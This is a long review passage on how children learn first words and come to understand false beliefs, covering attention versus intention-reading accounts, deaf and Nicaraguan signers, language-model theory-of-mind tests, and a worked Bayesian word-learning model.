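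Everyday scenes are more cluttered than slides. To measure how much this matters, some researchers show adults short clips of a parent talking to an infant, with the sound removed and a tone in place of one word, and ask them to guess what the parent was naming. In the first studies the adults guessed badly and didn't improve as they saw more clips, and the researchers concluded that real life is too noisy for cross-situational learning. Other researchers used similar clips and found that about half of the mothers' namings were easy to guess. Ambiguity also varied a lot between parents, and toddlers who had experienced less of it later had larger vocabularies.

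Adults watching a clip may also face more clutter than the child did. Colosimo describes how Yoshida and Smith put small cameras on the heads of toddlers at play and found that often only one or two objects were in view at a time. A toddler has short arms and holds things close to her face, so the toy she is interested in hides most of the others. She may still be looking at the wrong thing when her parent names something. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, an eye-tracking study of scenes filmed from the infant's viewpoint, treats cross-situational learning as useful here, because later scenes can correct a wrong first link.

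These findings support the statistical view, but they don't explain why the scenes are so clear. Perhaps parents wait until a toddler is looking at the spoon before they say "spoon". The toddler can then learn the word by simple association, but only because the parent has worked out what she is attending to. Word learning at home may therefore depend on the parent's social understanding, even if it doesn't depend on the child's. Studies of what the child can learn without social understanding don't measure how much the parent contributes.

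### A dispute about what is new to whom

At 24 months, children appear to do more than connect words with whatever is in front of them. In *The role of discourse novelty in early word learning*, Akhtar, Carpenter and Tomasello (1996) tested whether they take account of what a speaker has and hasn't seen. In one experiment, a child and two adults played with three objects that had no names, and the child played with a fourth while the adults were away. The adults later saw all four in a clear box, expressed excitement about the contents, and used a new word that could have meant any of them. The children learned it as the name of the fourth object, which was new to the adults but not to them. Akhtar and colleagues concluded that two-year-olds know that speakers talk about what is new to the speakers themselves, and that they judge newness from the speaker's point of view.

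This design can show that children don't simply attach a new word to an object they have never seen, but not why they chose the fourth object, which differed from the others in more than one way. The children had encountered three of the objects with the adults and the fourth without them. In *Memory and attention make smart word learning*, Samuelson and Smith (1998) thought this difference in context alone could explain the result.

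Their explanation relies on a familiar fact about memory, which Samuelson and Smith (2000) illustrate in *Grounding Development in Cognitive Processes*. People easily forget "donkey" in a list of animals, but they notice and remember it in a list of foods. When the adults returned, the child already associated three of the objects with them, so the fourth stood out in the same way. It would catch her attention just as she heard the word, and she wouldn't have to think about what the adults had missed.

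To test this, Samuelson and Smith repeated the procedure with 48 children aged 18 to 28 months. They made the target object stand out by changing where in the room the child encountered it, rather than through the adults' knowledge. The children again attached the new word to that object.

The experiment shows that the result doesn't require a difference in what the adults know. The children in the original study may still have used what the adults knew, because two different processes can lead a child to the same choice. The new result can also be explained socially. If an adult goes to a different part of the room to play with one object, the child may take this as deliberate and conclude that the adult is especially interested in it.

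Diesendruck, Markson and colleagues (2004), in *Two-year-olds' sensitivity to speakers' intent*, tested whether anything that makes an object stand out is enough for children to learn its name. In their study of 72 two-year-olds, a change of context singled out one object, on purpose for some children and by accident for others. If standing out were enough, the accidental change should have worked too, but children learned the word only when the change was intentional. They also did not learn it as the name of that object when the speaker knew nothing about what had happened before.

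This is strong evidence against the simplest attention account, in which a child links a word to whatever has just become conspicuous, but weaker evidence against more careful versions. An accident looks and sounds different from a deliberate act, and it might draw a child's attention to the mishap instead of the object. A new speaker also changes the context, so an object that stood out a moment ago might no longer do so. To rule out these possibilities, researchers would have to measure where children looked and show that they attended equally to the object in every condition but learned its name in only some.

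Even if Diesendruck and colleagues are right about two-year-olds, the children may have acquired their sensitivity to intentions through ordinary learning. Samuelson and Smith had already suggested how. Adults and children have similar perception and memory, so whatever catches an adult's attention is likely to catch a child's. A child who attaches words to the things she notices will therefore often be right about what the speaker meant. With repetition, she comes to associate the things she notices with what people are trying to communicate. On this account, intention-reading is a result of early word learning, and experiments on two-year-olds come too late to show whether it was also a cause.

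The same group has a similar explanation for Baldwin's bucket experiment. In *Moving Word Learning to a Novel Space*, Samuelson, Kucker and Spencer attribute children's success to memory for where the objects were. The children had repeatedly seen each object on its own side of the table, so when the adult said a word while looking towards one side, they could recall the object they had seen there.

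### Following hands instead of eyes

Even the spatial explanation assumes that the child notices where the adult is looking, which is hard in a room full of objects. In *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, Yu and Smith (2013) report that two-year-olds can't identify what someone is looking at from gaze alone when several targets are close together, and that older children and adults also find this difficult. They therefore studied how parents and infants coordinate their attention in ordinary play. They fitted 17 pairs with head-mounted eye trackers (eight more infants refused to wear the equipment) and gave them three unfamiliar toys at a time. The infants were 11 to 15 months old, and each pair played for four minutes.

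Parent and infant looked at the same toy at the same moment about a third of the time. The infant looked first in 46% of the longer episodes, and the parent in the rest. Yet the infants spent only about 12% of the time looking at their parents' faces, while the parents spent 37% looking at their infants' faces.

The infants mostly attended to hands. The parent, the infant or both were holding a toy 93% of the time, and people tend to look at what they are handling. An infant who looked at the toy in her parent's hand was therefore usually looking where her parent was looking. When the parent led, the infant followed in about 0.8 seconds on average. In the two seconds before she followed, the parent was more likely than usual to be holding that toy. She also looked at the parent's face more than usual, but at most 27% of the time, so following the parent's eyes could account for only a small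 part of the coordination. Parents looked at their infant's face more than usual before following the infant's attention, which suggests that they used gaze as well as hands.

A learner can use a social cue without thinking about minds. Drivers slow down when the brake lights ahead come on because the lights reliably go with braking, and they don't need to consider what the other driver wants. In the same way, a parent's hands reliably go with what the parent is attending to, and parents often talk about what they are attending to. An infant who merely tends to look at things in people's hands will therefore hear many words while looking at the objects they name. A learner that counts word-object pairs can use hands to give some pairs more weight than others. *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* reports that a computational model by Yu and Ballard learned words better when it used social cues.

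The play sessions can't show that infants merely followed hands without understanding the parent's intentions. Infants of this age already treat a reaching hand as directed at a goal, and Yu and Smith describe hands as a reliable cue to a parent's "momentary intentions". To test whether infants only follow hands, researchers would need situations in which a parent handles one object but means another. For example, a parent might pick up a cup to get it out of the way while asking for the spoon. An infant who only follows hands would link "spoon" with the cup. Yu and Smith didn't test whether the infants learned any words, and they acknowledge that playing with toys on a table favours hands as a cue. Parents also talk about things they don't hold, such as birds and the moon.

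### General learners and built-in knowledge

If Smith and Yu are right that a child can learn her first words with general abilities, then a general learning program should be able to do so as well, without a separate component for working out what people intend. Researchers have begun to test this. In *Learning word-referent mappings and concepts from raw inputs* (2020), Wai Keen Vong and Brenden Lake present a neural network that learns words across situations from raw inputs instead of the tidy lists of words and objects that earlier models used. They and their colleagues later trained a network on video from a camera worn by a single child.

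The best-known general argument against building in knowledge is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton looked back over 70 years of artificial intelligence research and saw a repeated pattern. Researchers put their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first. Then progress slowed, and a more general method that could use more computing power overtook it. In chess, researchers had tried to encode how strong players understand the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of possible moves. Sutton described similar histories in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommended two general methods, search and learning. His examples of what designers should not build in included simple ways of thinking about space, objects and "multiple agents".

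Pretraining a language model fits this advice well because it is a general method that benefits from more text and computing power. On Sutton's view, a designer who adds a special component for tracking beliefs is repeating the mistake of the chess researchers.

The standard reply is that every learner must have some inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without one has no grounds for predicting anything about a new case. In 2019 the roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton with an example from computer vision. The networks that had transformed the field were convolutional, which means they apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. Their designers had built in the assumption that a cat looks much the same wherever it appears in the image, which the networks would otherwise have needed far more data to learn.

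The infants in Smith and Yu's experiments had many biases too. They saw shapes as whole objects and were drawn to whatever had changed. A tendency to give each object one name would also have helped them with ambiguous words. None of these biases is a module for reading minds, but infants need some bias of this kind to use the statistics.

Sutton's argument is more plausible as a claim about which biases are worth having. Weak, widely applicable biases tend to remain useful as computing power grows, while detailed knowledge of one subject tends to become a limitation. A tendency to attend to other people and their goals is harder to classify than chess strategy. It would be useful almost everywhere in language, and a designer could build it in as a mild preference without specifying a theory of how minds work.

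The argument is also about the long run, when more data and computing power will be available. Sutton accepted that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. A developer who needs a model to understand its users this year might reasonably add something that a larger model would later make unnecessary. A child can't wait for more data, because she has to learn to talk from the few years of speech she hears.

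## The view that understanding minds grows out of language

Tomasello and Smith disagree about what children need to learn their first words, but both explain language learning through a child's other abilities. De Villiers and de Villiers argue that language also influences other abilities. In their view, children come to understand false beliefs partly by mastering sentences like "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard".

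### How a sentence could teach a child about beliefs

To predict where Maxi will look, a child has to keep in mind a claim she knows is false and treat it as his belief. A mental picture of chocolate in the cupboard is not enough, because a picture by itself doesn't claim anything. For example, it is hard to draw the fact that there is no giraffe beside you, though it is easy to say. A sentence can make a false claim and attribute it to somebody. In "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard", linguists call the part after "Maxi thinks" a complement clause, and it can be false while the whole sentence is true. Other subordinate clauses don't work this way, since "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread" can't be true if she never baked any.

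A child can't see thoughts, so it is not obvious how she would learn that the words after "think" can be false. De Villiers and de Villiers suggest that she learns this from verbs of speaking. If her father says he fed the dog and he didn't, she can hear the claim and find out that it is false. Once she knows that the words after "said" can be false, she can treat the words after "thought" in the same way.

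Three-year-olds find these sentences hard. In one test, an experimenter tells them that a woman said she found her slipper, but it was really a mouse. When the experimenter asks what the woman said she found, they answer "mouse", although they have just heard the right answer. Four-year-olds say "slipper". But if Anna tells a boy to play in the garden and he goes to sleep instead, three-year-olds correctly report that she told him to play, perhaps because "to play in the garden" doesn't claim that anything happened.

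Other psychologists think children learn about beliefs from something broader than this one kind of sentence. Children may learn by hearing people discuss what others think and feel, whatever the grammar. *Family Correlates of False Belief Understanding in Early Childhood*, a meta-analysis of 93 studies, found that children aged three to seven did modestly better on false belief tasks if their parents talked more about mental states, after accounting for the children's verbal ability. Or perhaps general language skill matters, and children who understand complement clauses just have more of it.

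### Whether language comes first

Milligan, Astington and Dack combined 104 studies of children under seven in a 2007 meta-analysis. Every kind of language skill they examined correlated with false-belief understanding. According to de Villiers and de Villiers, children's memory for complement clauses accounted for 44% of the variation in false-belief scores, compared with 29% for grammar, 27% for general language and 12% for the vocabulary children understood, but fewer studies had measured complement clauses. In studies that tested the same children more than once, early language predicted later false-belief understanding more strongly than early false-belief understanding predicted later language.

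A later meta-analysis gave less support to the idea that complement clauses are especially important. Of 18 studies that measured both complement clauses and general language, ten found that general language was more closely linked to understanding false beliefs. Six of those ten involved children learning Cantonese or Korean, in which the verb itself can indicate whether a belief is true. Children in Hong Kong still did poorly on the complement test at age six, so they can hardly have needed to pass it before they could understand false beliefs. But in Mandarin, a close relative of Cantonese, researchers have found a robust link between mastering complement clauses and understanding false beliefs.

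De Villiers and de Villiers tried to separate these influences by testing 258 children from preschools in Texas and Florida, most of them from low-income families. The children were about four and a half at the beginning of the school year and about five at the end. Each time, the researchers asked 14 false-belief questions and measured vocabulary, grammar, understanding of complement clauses, and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulsive response. They included inhibitory control because a child who knows where the chocolate is has to resist pointing there. Inhibitory control is part of executive function, which is a serious alternative to language as an explanation for false-belief understanding. In *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, Devine and Hughes found a moderate association between executive function and false-belief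 understanding across 102 studies.

Inhibitory control made only a small difference in the preschool study. Vocabulary at the start of the year predicted false-belief scores at the end about twice as strongly as complement clauses did, even after the researchers controlled for age and earlier false-belief scores. Among the end-of-year tests, complement clauses were the best predictor. De Villiers and de Villiers conclude that vocabulary and inhibitory control help children get started and that complement clauses matter most later on. But children took the end-of-year tests at about the same time, so those results can't show which ability came first. The study also gives some support to the idea that children learn from talk about minds. Some of the preschools had been randomly assigned a richer curriculum, with books and exercises about emotions, and their children averaged 9.25 out of 14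 on the false-belief questions, compared with 7.63 at the other preschools.

### Teaching children the sentences

Researchers can test more directly whether such sentences help by teaching them to some children and not others. Hale and Tager-Flusberg did this in 2003 with English-speaking children aged three and four. Children improved on false belief tasks after training on complement clauses or on false beliefs themselves, but not after training on relative clauses, which also put one clause inside another.

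Lohmann and Tomasello (2003), in *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding*, gave German-speaking children three training sessions. Some children handled deceptive objects, such as a sponge that looks like a rock, while an adult talked with them about what the object seemed to be and what it was. Their understanding of false beliefs improved even though the adult used no words for mental states. Children who heard sentences with complement clauses but never saw a deceptive object also improved. Those who saw the objects while the adult said almost nothing did not. *Training Syntax to Enhance Theory of Mind in Children with ASD*, which reviews this work as a basis for helping autistic children, notes that the most effective training has combined complement clauses with deceptive situations.

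Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues, in *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?*, point out that these experiments used complement clauses in the false-belief tests as well as in the training. Hale and Tager-Flusberg, for example, asked "What did you think was in the box when you first saw it?" Training might therefore have helped children understand the question without changing what they knew about beliefs. The training was also imprecise. Hale and Tager-Flusberg's complement group heard only two real complement clauses, because most of its training sentences quoted the speaker directly. In Lohmann and Tomasello's study, the group that was supposed to hear no complement clauses apparently heard "Let's hear what he says" 16 times.

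Boeg Thomsen and colleagues designed their own study to remove these problems. They trained 76 English three-year-olds in eight sessions over four weeks. All the children did the same activities with deceptive objects, peephole books and hiding games, while the experimenter described what was happening in one of three ways:

- in simple sentences, such as "This is a deer"
- with a first-person complement, such as "I say that this is a deer"
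- with a third-person complement, such as "He says that this is a deer".

None of the false belief tests contained a complement clause. Children who heard first-person complement sentences improved significantly more than those who heard simple sentences, but children who heard third-person complement sentences did not. The two complement groups did not differ significantly from each other.

This is good evidence that sentences can improve children's reasoning about beliefs, but it only partly fits the theory. Many researchers had expected third-person sentences to help more, because toddlers often use "I think" to mean "maybe", whereas "he thinks" has to refer to somebody's thought. Boeg Thomsen and colleagues suggest that first-person and third-person sentences help at different stages. De Villiers and de Villiers also accept that teaching children an ability through training does not show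 that they normally acquire it that way.

### Growing up with little language

Deaf children provide a different kind of test of this view. Those whose parents sign learn language from birth, as hearing children do, but those whose hearing parents don't sign may hear little speech and learn language years late, usually with no other developmental problem.

Schick, Villiers and Hoffmeister (2007), in *Language and theory of mind*, tested 176 deaf children aged between about four and eight, some of whom used American Sign Language and others spoken English. Children with deaf parents did as well as hearing children of the same age. Those with hearing parents were significantly behind, whether they signed or spoke. Vocabulary and understanding of complement clauses each predicted success, even on tests that used very little language. In such a test, a child may see a boy fishing with a bent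 rod, lift a flap to find a boot on the hook, and then choose a picture for the boy's thought bubble, where the right answer is a fish. So the children's difficulty was probably not just in understanding the question. Executive function does not explain their delay either, since de Villiers and de Villiers describe deaf children who matched their hearing peers on executive function but were still delayed in understanding false beliefs.

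Deaf signers in Nicaragua show that the delay can last into adulthood. Deaf children at special boarding schools there created a new sign language within the past few decades. Its first users had few ways to describe other people's perspectives. Younger children developed the language further, so older signers are often less fluent than younger ones. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Pyers and Senghas followed adolescent and adult signers for two years. They used a picture story, described in Scientific American, in which one boy leaves the room and another moves a toy. The signer then chooses between two final pictures, in which the first boy returns and looks in either the toy's old place or its new one.

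Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states and failed the test. They had lived among other people for decades, so social experience alone was not enough. Those whose signing developed during the two years also improved on the test. This is the most convincing evidence that language matters, although the researchers did not control who learned more signs. People who began to discuss thoughts more may have had richer conversations as well as better grammar.

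Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied deaf Nicaraguan adults who had no conventional language and communicated through gestures they had invented at home. They were as good as others at working out what another person could see, but a lifetime of watching people interact had not given them an understanding of false beliefs.

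The evidence from deafness is mixed. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* reviews a study of deaf young adults, which found that the age at which they learned to sign did not predict how well they understood sarcasm or bluffing. However, the study had few native signers, and its tests were probably written, which may have disadvantaged people with weaker English. Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, questions whether low scores on false belief tasks are enough to establish a deficit in social understanding.

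Hearing children with language difficulties have similar problems. Aalborg University's *Children with language impairment have more difficulties understanding Theory of Mind* describes a meta-analysis of 17 studies and 745 children. Children with specific language impairment scored almost one standard deviation below other children their age on theory-of-mind tests.

### Infants who seem to expect false beliefs

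In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds seem to understand false beliefs. The infants watched a toy move to a new hiding place while an actor couldn't see it. They looked longer when she then reached for the place where the toy really was, as if they had expected her to reach where she last saw it. Infants should not understand false beliefs at all if children need sentences about thinking before they can understand them in any way. Fifteen-month-olds know some words but are years away from understanding "she thinks that it's in the box".

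Baillargeon argues that infants already understand beliefs, and that three-year-olds fail the standard test because choosing an answer makes extra demands on them. Other psychologists suspect that infants use something simpler, such as the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill think infants can keep track of where a person expects an object to be, but not how she thinks of it. An infant might know that someone expects the sponge to be on the table without understanding that she thinks it is a rock. If so, children could still need language to understand how other people think of things.

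The findings are also in doubt. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tried to build on them in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, but the looking times of their 18-month-olds suggested no clear expectation about what a person with a false belief would do. They also point out that infants could pass some of these tests just by noticing that the person doesn't know something. A child who understands only that Maxi missed the move will not be surprised if he searches in the wrong place, but she has no reason to expect him to go to the cupboard.

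The largest test so far, ManyBabies 2, grew out of this dispute. In this collaboration, Schuwerk and colleagues found that adults' anticipatory looks, but not toddlers', depended in the predicted way on what a character knew. *Epistemic State-Based Action Anticipation*, the plan for the study, explains that failed replications had made researchers question whether anticipatory looks were a suitable measure. In pilot studies, toddlers looked ahead to where a character was going to achieve its goal, so the method could detect at least some of their expectations.

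ManyBabies 2 did not test false beliefs, and it used a different method from Onishi and Baillargeon, so it can't refute their findings. But its results make it harder to use the infant studies as an objection to the language view. They also cast some doubt on Powell and colleagues' suggestion that 18-month-olds can track knowledge and ignorance. The objection still has some support, because one study of only 19 children found that those who anticipated actions correctly as infants did better on the spoken test at four and a half. Other studies of preschoolers have found no consistent relationship between the two kinds of test.

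### How both directions could hold

Tomasello considers the evidence from false belief training compatible with his view that children learn words by reading intentions. Lohmann, Tomasello and Meyer (2012), in *Linguistic Communication and Social Understanding*, argue that children have to see other people as having intentions before they can learn a language, but may need language to reason about false beliefs. The Nicaraguan adults are consistent with this account. They could presumably tell what people meant by their gestures, since they communicated at home, yet they had not come to understand false beliefs.

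Children may even use their grasp of speakers' intentions to learn the word "think". In *Syntactic bootstrapping attitude verbs despite impoverished morphosyntax*, Huang, White and colleagues develop Valentine Hacquard and Jeffrey Lidz's proposal for how this could work. The words after "thinks" in "John thinks Mary will leave" could stand alone as a statement, unlike the words after "wants" in "John wants Mary to leave". People normally use statements to tell each other that something is true. A child who understands this could work out that "thinks", unlike "wants", is about taking something to be true.

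Their account also explains a common mistake. When Dora is playing but Boots wrongly believes that she is asleep, young children often say that the sentence "Boots thinks that Dora is asleep" is false. They may understand what Boots believes but wrongly assume that the speaker is using the sentence to tell them that Dora is asleep. In that case, their answer is weak evidence about whether they understand beliefs.

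It is still unclear what a child gains when she begins to pass the false belief task. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, treat a person's theory of mind as a small programming language with terms like "knows", "wants" and "thinks", in which she can build a model of any social situation. On this account, a three-year-old who cannot represent false beliefs has a more limited language, and she develops by extending it. This language is a mental code, not English. Hearing English sentences about thinking might prompt her to extend it, but she could also do so for other reasons.

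### From children's sentences to predicting text

A language model learns from far more sentences about thinking than any child hears, and from little else. If language is enough to teach belief reasoning, a model might learn it without anyone building it in. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on the language model GPT-3 in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* Text certainly contains some of the necessary information. Huang and colleagues built a program that learned to separate belief verbs from desire verbs in English and Mandarin, using only grammatical features of the speech that children hear. But the program relied on an assumption the researchers had supplied, that verbs followed by statement-like clauses express beliefs.

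The computer scientist Jacob Andreas gave a more general reason to expect models to learn about minds in a 2022 paper, *Language Models as Agent Models*. Bender and Koller had argued that a model trained on text sees words but never the intentions behind them. Andreas replied that writers' goals and beliefs affect what they write, so a model that predicts text well can gain by inferring them. His reasoning can be put in terms of probabilities. If *w* stands for the kind of writer who might have produced a passage, then

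P(next word | passage) = Σ P(next word | *w*, passage) × P(*w* | passage),

where the sum runs over all the possible kinds of writer. Suppose an article begins by calling the Moon landings staged. The passage makes some writers much more likely than others, and those writers will probably go on to say other false things about NASA. A good predictor should expect those claims, even if the rest of its training text contradicts them. This resembles a false belief task in that the model has to predict what somebody will say from what that person believes. Andreas did not conclude that a model has one coherent set of beliefs of its own. Its training text comes from people who disagree, and the beliefs it represents are those of whoever seems to be writing.

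The equation is true of any set of probabilities, so it does not prove that a network represents writers. A network could get much of the benefit by learning which phrases tend to follow others. Modelling a writer is also different from modelling a character. The writer of the story about Maxi knows where the chocolate is, but to predict that Maxi will go to the cupboard, a model also has to keep track of what Maxi knows. Pretraining rewards modelling both, but a model might be good at one and poor at the other.

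In February 2023, the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski opened the public debate about whether this had already happened with a paper called *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Kosinski gave models written versions of two classic tests, the mislabelled container and the moved object. Models from before 2022 solved almost none of the tasks. The November 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 93%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of nine-year-olds. He suggested that the ability might be a by-product of the models' improving language skills, which is close to what de Villiers and de Villiers believe about children.

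A later version of the paper used a stricter test, in which a model also had to get matching stories about true beliefs right. According to Hu and colleagues, this version covered 11 models, and the best, GPT-4, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. Kosinski presented two possibilities, that theory of mind had emerged in the models or that the tests had never measured it in people. The robot that passes the mirror test shows why these are not the only possibilities.

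"Spontaneously" also needs qualifying. OpenAI had trained the GPT-3 versions that did well to follow instructions after pretraining, so their success can't be credited to text prediction alone. It may still have been emergent, because nobody is known to have trained them for false belief tasks. Their success also doesn't show that they learned to solve these tasks from sentences about thinking. Researchers could test that by training a model on text without mental-state words.

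## Word-learning models with and without a speaker's intention

Researchers can give the same recordings to two simulated learners, one that represents the speaker's intention and one that only counts how often words and objects occur together. They cannot run this comparison with children, because nobody can raise a child who has no idea what speakers mean. The learners in this section all learn names for things. They provide evidence about intention-reading, but none of them has to work out what anybody believes.

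### A learner that guesses what the speaker means

A child could easily learn words if she could tell what her mother was talking about, which she could usually do if she already knew the words. Because a beginner can do neither, *Using Speakers' Referential Intentions to Model Early Cross-Situational Word Learning* (Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2009) presents a model that works out what the words mean and what the speaker is talking about at the same time.

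The model is an account of how utterances come about, which the learner then uses backwards. A speaker sees some objects, means to refer to some of them, and chooses words using a lexicon, a list of which words go with which objects. The learner sees the objects and hears the words, but has to infer the intention and the lexicon. It looks for the lexicon *L* that is most probable given the corpus *C*, meaning all the scenes so far:

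P(L | C) ∝ P(C | L) × P(L).

The last term favors small lexicons. It is proportional to e^(−α|L|), where |L| is the number of word-object links and α sets the strength of this preference. Adding a link is worthwhile only if it makes the recorded speech sufficiently more probable.

The other term, P(C | L), measures how well a lexicon explains what people said. Frank and colleagues treat the intention *I* as a subset of the objects *O* in view. If a ball and a cup are in view, the speaker may mean the ball, the cup, both or neither. "Neither" covers talk about absent things. The learner can't see which of these is true, so it adds up the probability of the words *W* over all of them, and then multiplies the results for all the scenes:

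P(C | L) = ∏(scenes) Σ(I ⊆ O) P(W | I, L) × P(I | O).

Frank and colleagues make every intention equally likely beforehand, so P(I | O) is the same for all subsets.

It remains to say how an intention produces words. The model ignores word order and treats each word separately. With probability γ, the speaker uses a word to refer, by picking one of the intended objects at random and then one of its names. Otherwise the word comes from the vocabulary at large, as "look" or "put" might. This gives

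P(W | I, L) = ∏(words w) [ γ × Σ(o ∈ I) P_R(w | o, L) / |I| + (1 − γ) × P_NR(w | L) ].

P_R is the chance of choosing this word as a name for object *o*, which is one half if the object has two names. P_NR is the chance of saying the word without referring to anything. Another parameter, κ, can lower P_NR for words in the lexicon.

### Two scenes worked through

Suppose a child sees only a ball and hears "ball". Later she sees a ball and a cup and hears "cup". Counting how often each word occurs with each object links "ball" to the ball, but leaves a tie for "cup", which has occurred once with the ball and once with the cup.

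For the intentional model, let γ and α both be 0.5, and let κ be 1, which switches off the extra penalty. The vocabulary has two words, so P_NR is 0.5 for each, and a word always has a probability of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 whatever the speaker means. Take the correct lexicon, in which each word names its own object. In the second scene, the probability of hearing "cup" depends on the intention as follows:

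| What the speaker means | Probability of "cup" |
|---|---|
| Nothing in view | 0.25 |
| The ball | 0.25 |
| The cup | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.50 |

The four intentions are equally likely, so the scene has a probability of 0.4375, their average. Other lexicons give different values:

| Lexicon | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Product | Product × size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
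| "ball" names the ball | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.076 |
| "ball" names the ball, "cup" names the cup | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.219 | 0.080 |
| Both words name the ball | 0.375 | 0.344 | 0.129 | 0.047 |
| Both words name the ball, and "cup" also names the cup | 0.375 | 0.531 | 0.199 | 0.044 |

The correct lexicon scores higher because, if "cup" were also a name for the ball, a speaker who meant the ball in the first scene would have said "cup" half the time, making "ball" less probable. The learner doesn't need to be given a rule that each object has one name. It can also estimate what the speaker meant in the second scene. The cup alone accounts for 0.75 of the 1.75 total in the first table, so the probability that the speaker meant only the cup is 43%, compared with 29% for both objects and 14% for each of the other possibilities.

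Its lead is small, though, and depends on α. If α were 1, the empty lexicon would score highest, and the learner would not learn any words until it had more evidence.

### What it learned from two play sessions

Frank and colleagues tested the model on two videos, each about ten minutes long, of mothers playing with infants who could not yet talk. For every line of the transcript, they listed the medium-sized objects the infant could see. They compared the model's lexicon with a list of correct word-object pairs, which included baby talk such as "moocow".

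Most of the competing models used simple statistics, such as how often a word and an object occurred together. The most sophisticated was a translation program of the kind Yu and Ballard had used, which treats the objects in view as words in another language. Precision is the share of a model's word-object pairs that were correct, recall is the share of all correct pairs it found, and the F score combines the two.

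| Learner | Precision | Recall | F score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence count | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Translation program (better version) | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Intentional model | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and object coincide than chance would predict, produced as many correct pairs as the intentional model. It also produced a great many wrong ones, which the intentional model mostly left out. The intentional model's 24 entries still included "put" and "on" as names for a ring, and "laugh" as a name for a cow.

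The model was also better at identifying what the mother was referring to. When it picked out an object, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 59% for the next most accurate model, though it found only 45% of the objects she referred to. Simple counting found 81% of them, but it made many more guesses, and only 27% were right.

These comparisons were fairly generous to the rival models, since Frank and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave each its best F score. Their own model had three adjustable settings, but it still scored 0.46 when they left only one adjustable. The main weakness is that the data covered only about 20 minutes of play. The translation program also did much worse than Yu and Ballard had reported on the same videos, perhaps because the two teams listed the objects and divided up the speech differently.

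The model also reproduced several findings about children. When a child sees a bird and an unfamiliar object and hears "dax", she usually takes the word to name the unfamiliar object. The model made the same choice, for the same reason as in the cup example. But several of the counting learners did too, and all the counting learners learned the words in Yu and Smith's artificial-language experiments with adults.

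A finding by the psychologist Fei Xu distinguishes the models better. Infants saw a duck and then a ball come out from behind a screen and go back, one at a time. Those who heard "a duck" and "a ball" seemed to expect two objects behind the screen, while those who heard "a toy" both times seemed to expect one. The intentional model gave a similar result. After two different words, finding one object was more surprising than finding two, because the words are easier to explain if the speaker was referring to two things. Frank and colleagues knew of no way for the counting learners to produce this result.

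### What the modeller assumed

Baldwin's bucket experiment, in which toddlers learned the name of a toy that only the adult could see, is the most obvious test of intention-reading. Frank and colleagues simulated it by telling the model which toy the speaker meant. The model then matched the word to the right toy, which they acknowledge is unsurprising. The simulation shows how a learner could use a speaker's intention once the learner knows it, but not how a toddler works out that intention from an adult looking into a bucket.

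Frank and colleagues built their model to assume that speakers have intentions and use words to refer to objects they have in mind. From the play sessions, the model only had to infer which objects the speaker meant in each scene and which words name them.

The model's intention variable, *I*, is also just a set of objects, with no goals, attention or beliefs attached. Renaming it "what this utterance is about" would leave the arithmetic unchanged. Frank and colleagues attribute the model's precision to its ability to separate words that refer from words that don't, and to treat an utterance as referring to nothing in view. Either ability would be useful to a learner with no concept of other people. The result is good evidence that learners benefit from representing reference, but much weaker evidence that they need the rich understanding of other people that Tomasello describes.

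### Adding gaze and hands

Other models use observable signs of what a speaker means. According to Frank and colleagues, Yu and Ballard considerably increased their translation program's recall by adding information about which objects the mother and infant were both attending to. However, people had marked this shared attention by hand, so the program never had to learn that looking at something is a sign of talking about it.

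Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum, in *A Bayesian Framework for Cross-Situational Word-Learning*, an earlier account of their model, had it learn this for itself. For each utterance, they recorded seven cues, including where the infant and mother were looking and what each was touching. Each cue had a base rate *b*, the chance that it would fall on any object, and a relevance *r*. An object the speaker did not mean received the cue with probability *b*, and an object she did mean received it with probability

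1 − (1 − b)(1 − r).

With a base rate of 0.1 and a relevance of 0.5, for example, the mother's hand would be on an object she meant 55% of the time and on any other object 10% of the time. The model estimated the base rate and relevance while it learned the words.

Two cues consistently mattered, the infant's own gaze and the mother's hand. The importance of the hand fits Yu and Smith's finding that infants coordinate attention with their parents largely by watching hands. The cues did not improve the lexicon when the model had all the data, but when it had only every other utterance, the F score was 0.43 with cues and 0.37 without. Cues may therefore help most when a learner has heard a word only a few times, though the difference is small and comes from a very small corpus.

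Cues also let the model do things it otherwise couldn't. When a mother said only "see that?", it inferred from the infant's gaze and the mother's hand that she meant the toy cow. It could learn a new word from a single scene with two unfamiliar objects if the speaker looked at one of them, which children can do at 18 months but not at 12 months.

Johnson, Demuth and Frank (2012), in *Exploiting Social Information in Grounded Language Learning via Grammatical Reduction*, used a different kind of model, based on methods for learning grammars. Social cues, such as whether the caregiver was looking at or touching an object, improved every version they tried. The models also learned how important each cue was while learning the words. A designer need not specify that gaze matters more than, say, elbow movements, but does have to supply gaze and touch as inputs.

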